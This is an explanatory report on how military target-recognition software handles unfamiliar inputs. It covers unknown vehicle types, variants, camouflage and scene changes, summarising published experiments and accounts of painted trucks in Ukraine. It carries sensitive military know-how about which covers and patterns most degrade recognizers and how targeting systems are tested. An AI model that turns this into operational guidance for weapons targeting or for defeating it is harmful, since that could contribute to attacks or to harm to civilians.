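# How military target recognizers behave on unfamiliar inputs, and how that is tested

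## What counts as a novel input to a target recognizer?

Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes of military interest, such as a type of tank or howitzer. Engineers have worked on it for decades, using images from cameras, thermal imagers and radar. They used to write the decision rules themselves, or at least choose the image features the software relied on. Much current research instead uses machine learning, in which the software derives its decision procedure from examples. A recognizer is any software that both detects and classifies objects, whether or not it uses machine learning.

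A learned recognizer is trained on images of a limited number of vehicles and places, and in use it will receive images of others. Any input unlike the training data is novel, such as a make of lorry that nobody photographed, a familiar tank under a net, or the same tank in snow. These cases call for different responses, and for some of them nobody has settled on the right one.

### How a learned recognizer is made and used

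According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers using machine learning have a model learn a procedure for finding the answer from a large number of examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs, instead of designing the procedure themselves. In target recognition, the examples are images in which somebody has marked each vehicle and recorded its type. Developers fit the model to one part of these images (the training set), use a second part to decide when to stop training (the validation set), and hold back a third to measure the model's performance (the test set).

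Military collections are often small. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector for 15 types of military vehicle on 360 photographs, 24 of each type, with 150 more for validation and 432 for testing. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) describes a set of 18 types with about 50 images each, of which 16 per type were used for training and 4 for validation. Such small sets can suffice because developers rarely train a network from scratch. The TNO group adapted a network already trained on large general image collections to their vehicles.

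Training adjusts the network one batch of images at a time. The network turns the pixels into a score for each class on its list, often with a final step, the softmax, that scales the scores to add up to 1. A training program then compares the scores with the true label. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei et al., 2022), a paper from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, the main penalty for an image is −log(*p*), where *p* is the score of the correct class. A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The program shifts the network's internal parameters to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole set many times. Every image carries a label from the list, so the network is never trained to answer "none of these". A recognizer trained this way and used without any further check is called a closed-set recognizer,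 because it gives every object it classifies a known label.

Safaei and colleagues divide the work of a recognizer in use into detection and classification. Detection picks out regions that may hold a target, for instance because something in them moves or stands out from the background. Classification extracts features from each region and assigns it to a class. Some newer networks, including the TNO detector, output the bounding box and the class together. Each label comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold below which the system reports nothing. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real targets. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that testers check this tradeoff against users' needs, since some missions can tolerate false alarms better than misses.

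An input can be novel to one sensor and ordinary to another, because sensors record different things. Fresh paint on a truck, for example, greatly changes a colour photograph but may do little to a radar image. Visible-light cameras record reflected light and produce pictures that people read easily. Thermal infrared imagers record emitted heat, so they work in darkness, and a vehicle with a hot engine looks different from the same vehicle parked overnight. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from echoes that a moving platform collects, in any weather, day or night. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), each pixel encodes the energy and timing of radar echoes, and only an experienced analyst can make out the subtle differences between such images. SAR images also change with the depression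 angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar beam strikes the scene.

### Four kinds of novelty

The simplest case is an **unknown class**, an object type absent from the training data. Safaei and colleagues used visible and thermal images of eight vehicles, six military and two civilian (a pickup and a sport vehicle). They trained on five, drawn at random, and kept the other three for the test. If the draw leaves out the 2S3, a tracked howitzer with a turret, the recognizer has no label for it in the test, though it shares many features with a tank.

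A **variant of a known class** differs less from the training data. MSTAR, a US set of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s, includes three versions each of the T72 tank and the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle. The versions differ slightly in equipment such as side skirts, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026). Researchers count training on one version and testing on another among MSTAR's "extended operating conditions", along with changes of depression angle (*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, 2025).

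**Altered appearance** means the vehicle is the same but its covering has changed. Stein and colleagues collected photographs of vehicles such as the Panzerhaubitze 2000, a German self-propelled howitzer, under branches, netting and multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. Most were close-ups with the vehicle in plain view, so it was seldom hard to find. But the covering hid the cues that distinguish one turreted, tracked vehicle from another.

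A **new scene or sensor view** can make an input novel even when the vehicle itself is unchanged. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on images from sandstone and bare-soil sites in a large public radar collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, then tested them on the same types at factory, urban and woodland sites. Another experiment changed the depression angle, so that a truck the radar had imaged at 15° appeared at 60°. The paper that introduced the collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), argues for such data because MSTAR's ideal collection conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved.

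Field images mix all of these. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) describes one set recorded in Norway and France for STORE, a European Defence Fund project. It includes military and civilian vehicles, snow, rain, camouflage and trees blocking the view. Researchers separate the kinds of novelty because they could not tell from a single accuracy figure for such a set which kind caused the errors.

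### Reject it or recognize it?

A recognizer should decline to name an unknown vehicle but still name a known tank under netting. These requirements conflict because in both cases the software can tell only that the image looks unlike its training data.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) formalizes the distinction by dividing an image's attributes into semantic attributes, which determine its category, and covariate attributes, which can vary without changing it. Semantic shift occurs when the distribution of semantic attributes differs between training and use, and covariate shift occurs when the distribution of covariate attributes does. Their example is a car's perception system trained only on cars in daylight. Encountering a bicycle would be a semantic shift, and driving at night would be a covariate shift. For military vehicles,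 the layout of hull, wheels and gun would be semantic, while netting, snow and viewing angle would be covariate. Open-set recognition, which means classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones, deals with semantic shift. Out-of-distribution detection, which scores how unlike the training data an input is, often covers both. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) places the two fields in one framework.

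Variants fit this scheme badly, because the group they fall into depends on the list of labels. Alblas and colleagues use one set of images with labels for exact types, such as 2S1 and 2S3, and another with labels for functions, such as self-propelled artillery. If the 2S3 is missing from the training images, a recognizer trained on exact types should reject an image of one as an unknown class, while a recognizer trained on functions should accept the same image as a new-looking member of a known class.

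A recognizer should also only have to tolerate so much alteration. If netting hides every usable sign of a tank's type, the system should report that it cannot tell. Some researchers hold that a model should cope with every covariate shift and reject only new categories. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues instead that changes range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, that inputs at the far end should be rejected, and that there is no agreed boundary between the two. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) attributes a third position to Averly and colleagues, that a system should reject whatever its particular model would get wrong. This is sensible for operators but awkward for testers, because the expected answer then depends on the model under test, and a weak recognizer earns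 credit for rejecting camouflaged tanks that a better one would name.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven algorithms for detecting unfamiliar inputs on everyday photographs. None could reject a large share of the new categories without also discarding many altered images of old categories that the model had classified correctly. A tester who measures only how many unknown vehicles a system rejects will not see how many correct classifications it also discards.

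### The missing specification

Ordinary software testing checks a program's output against a specification. A recognizer's specification lists targets, but it cannot list everything else that might appear in front of the sensor.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined this problem for road vehicles in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. The safety standard ISO 26262 assumes complete safety requirements for every component, but rules only partly capture a category such as "pedestrian", so people fall back on examples. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative. Weighting the standard's testing methods by how strongly it recommends them, they judged that only about half (0.52) remain usable without a specification,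 compared with nearly all (0.97) when there is a specification but the model is opaque. These estimates rest on their own reading of one automotive standard, but they suggest that the missing specification is a bigger obstacle to testing than the opacity of neural networks.

Military vehicles seem easier to specify than pedestrians. A T-72 is a manufactured object with drawings and a parts list, so an army can define it with some precision. Such definitions cover only the listed classes, not everything else a recognizer might encounter. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) doubts that a complete specification is possible, because no model of an open environment covers all the relevant properties.

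A rule that labels everything outside the list of known classes "unknown" settles the case of a school bus. It leaves open whether an input is novel when it is a pickup with a machine gun on its bed, since "pickup" is a known class, or a tank whose crew has welded a metal roof over the turret. Developers also cannot simply train a recognizer to follow the rule. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that an "anything else" class works only if its examples share some structure and represent the inputs that will turn up later, and nobody knows in advance whether they will.

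In practice, the training data serve as an implicit specification, according to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), so a novel input is one that the specification doesn't cover. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) concludes that the operating boundaries of such models are hard to pin down and that nobody can validate the complete domain of use. Alblas and colleagues, writing about defence, likewise say that the space of possible images is essentially unlimited, so testers judge a model by its behaviour on a finite set of samples. Department of Defense officials, in a separate text on testing AI-enabled systems, consider comprehensive testing of very large state spaces feasible only when the performance envelope can be described, so that testers can interpolate between the points they tried.

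Using human performance as the benchmark does not solve the tester's problem. The Department of Defense guidebook gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a requirement to avoid. That wording leaves unclear whether the system must match people's best or average performance, and whether the standard is the best human or a typical one.

### What can come out, and what it could mean

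A single object in view can lead to four outcomes, whose consequences depend on what the object is and whether a person checks the report before anyone acts on it.

| Outcome | The object is a military target | The object is a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | The intended result, including for a known vehicle under camouflage | Possible only if the class list includes civilian types; it tells the user to leave the vehicle alone |
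| Wrong known label | One military type passes for another, which may matter little or may confuse enemy with friendly equipment; a "pickup" label could hide the target | The vehicle appears as a military target, and an attack on civilians could follow |
| Rejection ("unknown") | Right for an unknown class, and a prompt for a person to look; a loss if the vehicle was a known type | Right if the type is not on the list; somebody still has to establish what it is |
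| No detection | The target goes unreported and nothing prompts a second look | No false alarm, but the area may seem empty of civilians when it is not |

Rejection and non-detection can look the same to the user. If the software handles a doubtful object by dropping it below the reporting threshold, the screen shows nothing, just as it would if the system had missed the object. Rejection helps only if the system displays the object and marks it as unidentified.

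Standard scoring also obscures the difference between mislabeling a target and mistaking another object for a target. The Department of Defense guidebook counts true and false positives and negatives for each label. A tank labeled as a howitzer counts as two errors, a false negative for tanks and a false positive for howitzers. A bus labeled as a tank counts as only one, so the tank mistake scores as worse. The guidebook therefore calls for evaluators to relate these counts to the mission's needs.

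The share of a recognizer's reports that are wrong also depends on the mix of objects it sees. Suppose a stretch of road carries 100 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, and a recognizer labels 95% of the tanks correctly and 2% of the civilian vehicles as tanks. It produces 95 correct tank reports and 200 false ones, so about two in three of its tank reports are actually civilian vehicles. A test set made up only of listed military types would measure the 95% but not the false reports on civilian vehicles.

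## What happens when a recognizer meets a vehicle type it was never taught?

A closed-set recognizer shown an unknown vehicle either labels it as one of the classes it was trained on or reports nothing. Wrong labels come from the classification step and most misses come from the detection step, so testing only one step measures only part of the problem.

### Why the wrong label is usually a look-alike

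The softmax, the final step that scales a network's scores to add up to 1, forces the recognizer to choose a label from its list. Suppose a recognizer has three classes (tank, infantry fighting vehicle and lorry) and an image of an unlisted howitzer produces raw scores of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the software reports a tank. Raw scores of −6, −8 and −10 would give the same result, because only the differences between scores matter. The output can show that the object is more like a tank than a lorry, but not that it is unlike both. Xiao, Li and Wang (2024) point out in *OSAD* that scaling the known classes to a total of 1 leaves no probability for anything else.

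A recognizer tends to give an unknown vehicle the label of a known type that looks like it, because it is trained to use whatever features separate the known classes. If the tank is the only tracked vehicle with a turret on the list, tracks and a turret become good evidence for "tank", so a howitzer with both tends to be labeled a tank. Xiao and colleagues describe a trained network as dividing the whole space of image features among the known classes, with no region set aside for others. An unknown vehicle falls into the region of the class whose features it shares.

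A detector can label an unfamiliar object as a similar class it was taught. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) includes everyday photographs in which detectors with no giraffe class labelled a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse, and detectors with no bed class labelled a bed as a sofa. These pictures were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happens. A person may not notice the similarity that leads to such an error, because the network compares only the features it has learned to use.

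Safaei and colleagues tested recognition of military vehicles with five known types and three withheld from training. A recognizer that can't answer "unknown" gets every image of a withheld type wrong, so if all eight types supplied equal numbers of test images, it could be right on at most 62.5% of them. The researchers' simplest baseline called an object unknown if its highest softmax score was low. With the three withheld types counted as a single "unknown" class, this baseline was right on 81.1% of visible-light images and 78.1% of thermal images across all the distances tested. Its accuracy on visible-light images fell from 85.3% at 1,000 metres to 79.7% at 3,000 metres. Safaei and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller size of distant targets, which makes it hard for the network to learn features that distinguish even the known types. These accuracies don't separate unknown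 vehicles given known labels from known vehicles wrongly called unknown, so they don't show which error was more common.

The researchers also cropped each vehicle out of its image using the bounding box supplied in the dataset. The recognizer did not have to find the vehicles, so the test could not measure how often it would miss one.

### Why a detector may report nothing

Engineers had long known that a detector must reject most of an image, because most regions contain nothing of interest. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020), partly funded by the US Naval Research Laboratory, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues asked whether that ability carries over to unknown objects, and sorted the detectors of the time by how they handled rejection.

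Early detectors could not reject an image patch. They divided a probability of 1 among the known classes for every patch, and produced so many false detections that developers abandoned the approach. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, added a "background" class trained on regions without labelled objects. RetinaNet made a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so it could reject all of them. The YOLO family first estimated whether a region held any known object ("objectness") and then which one.

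None of these designs reliably keeps unknown objects out. A background class learns from samples such as grass, trees and sky, which may not resemble the unknown objects it meets later. Dhamija and colleagues found that the background class usually gets a higher probability than the correct class, even when the object is known. The software therefore doesn't let it overrule the other classes, and compares each known class with a threshold separately. YOLO's objectness score, which its developers meant to indicate known objects, was also high for many unknown ones. In one of their examples, a Faster R-CNN trained on 20 everyday classes that did not include elephants labelled elephants as a cow and a horse.

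Training also produces the opposite error, missing unfamiliar objects, because the detector learns to ignore anything in the training images that nobody labelled. Xiao and colleagues suspect this is why their detector was worse at finding unknown aircraft in tests where, by their account, training had treated such aircraft as background. The same could happen if annotators of a military collection marked the tanks but not the lorries behind them, since training would then penalize the detector for reporting lorries.

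The reporting threshold also removes some unknown objects. A detector typically generates about 1,000 candidate boxes per image and discards those that score below the threshold. Developers usually set this threshold to give the best results on known classes.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector makes an error when it fails to report an unknown object. Dhamija and colleagues consider this correct, because they see a detector's job as finding the listed objects and ignoring the rest. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindMeIfYouCan* that overlooking an unknown object can be as dangerous as mislabelling it. For a target recognizer, the answer depends on whether anyone takes an empty screen to mean that no civilians are present.

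### Unknowns that resemble known classes, and unknowns that do not

Montoya and colleagues grouped unknown objects by their similarity to the training classes. They used detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs whose 20 classes include dog, cat, horse, cow and television. "Near" unknowns, such as foxes, leopards, zebras and laptops, resembled a training class, and "far" unknowns did not. For a "farther" group, they used detectors trained on road scenes and tested them on general photographs. They manually removed images that contained known classes, because an existing benchmark had counted correct detections of people as errors.

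Faster R-CNN and two newer detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, located near unknowns more often than far and farther ones, but also gave them known labels more often. They mostly missed the far and farther unknowns. Even with an added step that flagged unfamiliar detections, the systems correctly identified only about 14% of near unknowns and between 3% and 9% of farther ones, depending on the method. The added step could not recover objects the detector had missed.

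In the older benchmark, a Faster R-CNN detector trained on road scenes and used alone detected nothing in 59% of the images in one set of unknowns and 45% in another. The version trained on Pascal VOC detected nothing in 27% and 36% of images from the same two sources. Some of these images contained people or other known objects, so the shares for images with only unknown objects are probably higher.

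The comparison of near with far unknowns is sound because the same detectors were tested on both. The farther group is harder to interpret because its detectors were trained on different data and were weaker even on the classes they had been taught. On a standard 100-point measure of detection quality, Faster R-CNN scored 31 on road scenes and 49 on Pascal VOC. Some of the extra misses may therefore reflect a poorer detector or a harder task.

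New military vehicle types probably behave mostly like near unknowns, since a new armoured vehicle has a similar hull, tracks or wheels to known ones. A recognizer trained on such vehicles would tend to detect a new one but misidentify it. It would be more likely to miss an object with an unfamiliar shape, such as a radar trailer. This is an inference from photographs of animals and furniture.

### Unknown aircraft in radar images

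Xiao and colleagues ran the closest published equivalent on military-style sensor data. They annotated aircraft of eight types, A to H, in 57 large synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images taken at 1-metre resolution by the Chinese satellite GF-3. They trained detectors on 830 labelled aircraft of types A to E and withheld F, G and H. They tested their own method and a plain Faster R-CNN, which has no "unknown" label.

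The tests ran in two series, each adding one unknown type at a time. The "mixed" series combined 40 images containing only known types with a growing number of images of unknown types.

| Test series | Unknown types | Aircraft in the test, known and unknown | Unknown aircraft that Faster R-CNN labelled as a known type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 598 | 35 |
| Standard | 2 | 681 | 55 |
| Standard | 3 | 826 | 96 |
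| Mixed | 1 | 401 | 40 |
| Mixed | 2 | 499 | 86 |
| Mixed | 3 | 510 | 108 |

The paper does not count the unknown aircraft separately, so these figures are not error rates, but the mixed series allows a rough estimate. A separate test without unknown types also used 40 images, which contained 170 aircraft. If these are the same 40 images, the last test in the table contained about 340 unknown aircraft, and Faster R-CNN gave a known label to 108 of them, or 32%. The same method gives 17% with one unknown type and 26% with two. Most of the other unknown aircraft presumably went unreported.

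In one example scene from the paper, Faster R-CNN labelled every unknown aircraft as type D. In another, it found only one unknown aircraft, also labelled it D, and missed the rest. Both Faster R-CNN and the researchers' own detector also missed a large type H aircraft parked near a dense row of small ones. The researchers attributed this to difficulty with objects of very different sizes.

Scoring Faster R-CNN only on the five known types would not have revealed this. Its mean average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 94.2% on those types in the test without unknown types and 95.8% in the standard test, which included three unknown types.

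The researchers repeated the exercise on a public collection of 2,000 radar images showing seven aircraft classes, four of them known. Faster R-CNN gave known labels to 7 or 8 unknown aircraft in the standard series and to 18 to 34 in the mixed one. However, one of the four known classes was "other", so an airliner from an unknown class labeled "other" would count as an error even though the label is arguably true.

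### Models that accept any class name

Vision-language models appear to avoid the problem because they have no fixed class list. Developers train them on huge numbers of captioned images from the web, and users supply the class names as text. The model converts the image and each name into a string of numbers called an embedding, then reports the name whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A user can add "T-90" to the list without retraining the model.

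Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that vision-language models still have unknown classes. An object is unknown if its name is not on the user's list, even if the training data contained many pictures of it. The software still gives it the closest name on the list.

To measure this, the researchers showed six such classifiers, including the widely used CLIP, 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. They tested each photograph once with the full list of names and once with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. They then looked for a confidence threshold that would separate the correct answers of the first round from the errors of the second. When the threshold was loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were right. When it was strict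 enough to make 95% of the accepted answers right, it kept at most 11% of the correct answers. These percentages depend on the share of trials that lacked the correct name, which was half in this test.

Seven detectors of the same kind did no better on about 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes. When the researchers removed the names of everything in an image, the detectors produced between 20 and 300 wrong detections per image. The researchers had set no minimum score, and many of these detections scored low. But even with a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at best about one accepted detection in five was right.

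Miller and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding related nouns from a dictionary database to the classifiers' list of names, but both ordinary accuracy and the separation of known from unknown got worse. Each added name may match an image better than the correct name does.

These tests used everyday objects, so the size of the effect for military vehicles is unknown, but the same mechanism applies. An operator would have to anticipate each vehicle type to name it, and a name helps only if the model has learned to connect it with the right images. Web captions for an obscure variant of an armoured vehicle may be scarce or wrong.

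### Off-the-shelf detectors on military images

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well publicly available detectors perform without any military training data. The images came from the STORE project, the European collection from France and Norway described earlier. Only the project's partners have access to the collection, so none of the detectors can have trained on it. The test set had 3,316 video frames with 5,414 marked people and 5,269 marked vehicles, including T62 and T72 tanks, BMP1 infantry fighting vehicles, 2S1 and 2S3 howitzers, and civilian cars and vans.

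The researchers compared eight detector families, six of them versions of YOLO and two based on transformers, which are networks that relate all parts of an image to one another. They tested each detector as supplied (zero-shot) and again after further training on VisDrone, a set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. The table gives the average precision, in percent, of the strongest version from five of the eight families. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the hand-drawn box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

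| Detector | From the air, as supplied | From the air, after tuning | From the ground, as supplied | From the ground, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

Tuning on civilian drone images improved detection from the air and worsened it from the ground. YOLO-World, which accepts class names as text, had no clear advantage over RT-DETR, which doesn't. Small objects seen from the air were hardest, and no detector reached 10% on them under a stricter measure that requires closer overlap. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images remains crucial. The low scores make that plausible, but the study includes no detector trained on military images, so it does not measure how much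 such training would help.

Unfamiliar vehicles are only one possible cause of the low scores. All the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway, so differences between the two views could also stem from snow or terrain. Some errors came from the scoring method. When the hand-drawn box included a tank's gun barrel but the predicted box stopped at the hull, the reduced overlap could cause a correct detection to be counted as wrong.

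The study's most important limitation for unknown classes is that it merged all civilian and military vehicles into one class, "vehicle", to compare detectors trained on civilian categories. In the zero-shot runs, the categories mapped to this class included car, bus, train, boat and airplane. A detector that called a T72 a train therefore received full credit, so the scores cannot reveal forced labelling. Nor do they show whether the detectors missed tanks more often than vans, because the paper gives no separate results for the two. With equal numbers of each, a detector that missed every tank could score the same as one that missed every van. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a human operator would still have to judge the threat from each reported vehicle.

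## What happens when a known vehicle is camouflaged or altered?

A recognizer can also fail on a type of vehicle it was trained to recognize if the crew has covered, repainted or rebuilt it. In tests on photographs of military vehicles, camouflage and partial hiding greatly reduced recognizers' accuracy, and training on artificially covered vehicles restored some of it. Reports from the war in Ukraine suggest the same effect but contain almost no measurements.

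### What a cover takes away

A Leopard 2 and a T-90 both have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks, so a network that tells them apart must rely on finer features, such as the shape of the turret front. If branches cover the turret, the image may still show a tracked vehicle with a gun but give little evidence of which tank it is.

Camouflage also reduces the contrast between a vehicle and its background. Netting in the colours of a treeline weakens the edges where the hull meets the trees. This may matter little in a close-up, but it could determine whether the detector reports a distant vehicle that fills only a few dozen pixels.

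According to Stein and colleagues, foliage and netting break up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral camouflage mainly changes the surface texture and leaves the outline largely intact. Added armour gives the vehicle a new outline. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, mentions cages, nets and spikes on both sides' vehicles in Ukraine. Neither experiment described below tested added armour, so its effect on recognizers has to be inferred.

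Networks can also learn visual shortcuts, cues that work on the training images but fail elsewhere. If every training photograph of a truck shows dark green paint, nothing in training discourages the network from using the colour to identify trucks.

### How much accuracy camouflage costs

Stein and colleagues trained a detector on plain photographs of 15 vehicle types and tested it on 303 web photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Foliage covered the vehicle in 93 of these, netting in 141 and multi-spectral camouflage in 69. The camouflaged photographs showed only seven vehicle types: the M1A2, T-90 and Leopard 2 tanks, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, and the Fennek, a wheeled reconnaissance vehicle. Those with multi-spectral camouflage showed only four types. The researchers used 190 plain photographs of the same seven types for comparison.

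The measure was mean average precision (mAP). For each vehicle type, a scoring program ranks all detections with that label by confidence. At each correct detection, it records the precision, which is the share of detections so far that are correct. Average precision is roughly the mean of these values over all vehicles of that type, counting each missed vehicle as zero. Suppose there are four T-90s, and the detector's first, second and fourth detections are correct and its third is wrong. The precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the correct detections and 0 for the missed tank, so the average precision is 0.69. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all vehicle types and over a range of requirements for how much the predicted box must overlap the true one, from 50% to 95%.

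A detector loses points for wrong labels, missed vehicles and loosely drawn boxes, so an mAP of 57 out of 100 does not mean that the detector named 57% of vehicles correctly.

The detector trained on plain vehicles scored 86.6 on plain vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. To reduce this drop, Stein and colleagues added camouflage to the training photographs with Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, two models that edit images according to written instructions. They mixed 1,080 edited images with repeated copies of the 360 originals. As a control, they instead covered parts of the training photographs with black bars, which don't resemble camouflage. The table gives the mean mAP over three training runs.

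| Training images | Plain vehicles | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% edited with Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 25% edited with Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 25% edited with fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
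| 50% edited with fine-tuned Qwen | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Training on images edited with the standard Qwen model produced the largest gains on foliage (20.1 points) and netting (14.4 points), but lowered the score on multi-spectral camouflage by 4.5 points. The largest gain on multi-spectral camouflage, 4.4 points, came from a different detector. Stein and colleagues think Qwen could not draw this camouflage convincingly because pictures of it are rare in general image collections. They fine-tuned Qwen on 14 real photographs of the camouflage, each paired with a version from which Qwen had removed the cover. Detectors trained on images from the fine-tuned model did better on multi-spectral camouflage and worse on foliage.

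The black bars alone raised the overall camouflage score by 5.8 points, compared with 13.1 for Qwen's images. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice with partly hidden vehicles, whatever hides them. The best detector still scored 17.8 points lower on camouflaged vehicles than on plain ones. When a detector was trained only on Flux's edited images, without the originals, the score fell to 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on plain ones. The researchers attribute this drop to the detector learning artefacts of the editing.

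Most of the test photographs were close-ups, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether camouflage would stop a detector from finding a distant vehicle. The plain and camouflaged pictures show different vehicles in different places, so some of the 29.8-point drop may come from the setting. The multi-spectral images average about 17 per type and include no howitzers, which are easy to confuse with tanks. The absence of howitzers may partly explain why the loss was smaller. The researchers also compared several mixing ratios on the test images and highlighted the best one, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. They tested only one detector design.

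### Hiding part of the vehicle

Real camouflage both hides a vehicle and changes its look. An earlier TNO paper, *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested only the effect of hiding. The researchers ran nine pre-trained versions of CLIP, the vision-language classifier described above, on images of 18 vehicle types. They covered from 0% to 100% of each test image with flat grey, in steps of 5 percentage points. In three patterns the grey formed larger blocks: a curtain sliding in from the left, six vertical bars, and random squares of a grid. In the other two it was scattered over the image as thin streaks, to imitate rain, or as dots one to three pixels wide, to imitate snow.

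The normalized area under the curve (NAUC) summarizes each model's resistance to covering. It is the model's average accuracy over all levels of covering divided by its accuracy on uncovered images. A model that is right 80% of the time on uncovered images and 48% of the time on average across the levels has an NAUC of 60%. In practice no model can reach 100%, because a fully covered image leaves nothing to recognize.

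Scattered covering reduced accuracy far more than blocks did. One of the stronger models, which was right on 81.0% of uncovered images, had an NAUC of about 61% for rain and snow and 79% for the other three patterns. With around 80% of the image covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points to about 59% with bars, and by 60.2 points to about 21% with rain.

A likely reason is that bars leave some parts of the vehicle untouched, while streaks slightly degrade almost every part. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced one model's answer fit this explanation. Under the sliding curtain, those regions stayed on the visible part of the vehicle, but with rain over only 20% of the image, they began to spread into the background. Netting breaks up a vehicle's whole surface, so it probably acts more like the rain than the bars.

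Accuracy on clear images did not predict this resistance. Two of the models were each right on 34.8% of uncovered images, but their NAUCs for snow differed. The convolutional network, which builds its features up from small neighbourhoods of pixels, scored 38.2%, and the transformer, which relates all parts of the image from the start, scored 60.0%.

The researchers also trained one model further on 16 images per vehicle type, adjusting only the final classification step in one version and the whole network in another. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, which gives the average accuracy over all levels of snow.

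| Version of the model | Accuracy on uncovered images | NAUC for snow | Average accuracy under snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Final step trained | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
| Whole network trained | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% |

The paper reports that training raises accuracy but lowers robustness. Part of this trade-off comes from the measure, as the researchers acknowledge, because NAUC divides by accuracy on clean images, which training has raised. The fully trained model was at least as accurate as the supplied one at every level of snow. Training only the final step was less successful. It raised accuracy by 28.4 points on clear images but, on average, not at all under snow. With 30% of the image covered, accuracy fell from 49.1% before training to 43.1% after.

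Grey dots are a crude substitute for weather or leaves. The researchers ran each evaluation only once, on roughly 30 test images per type. The models only had to classify the pictures, so the experiment did not measure how often they would fail to detect a vehicle.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Around the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks in black-and-white or green-and-white paint began to circulate on social media. Newdick identifies Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers even the wheels and tyres. At the time, Ukraine was using drones, some with software that picks out targets, to strike supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The photographs do not show whether the paint works.

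Two experts have inferred from the way recognizers learn that the patterns have an effect, though neither reported a test. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the patterns would certainly affect a detector if its database did not include them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint moves the trucks "out of distribution". *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a page by his group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, explains that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data.

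In 2023 Russian forces began laying old tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane covered this way, but she gave no figures.

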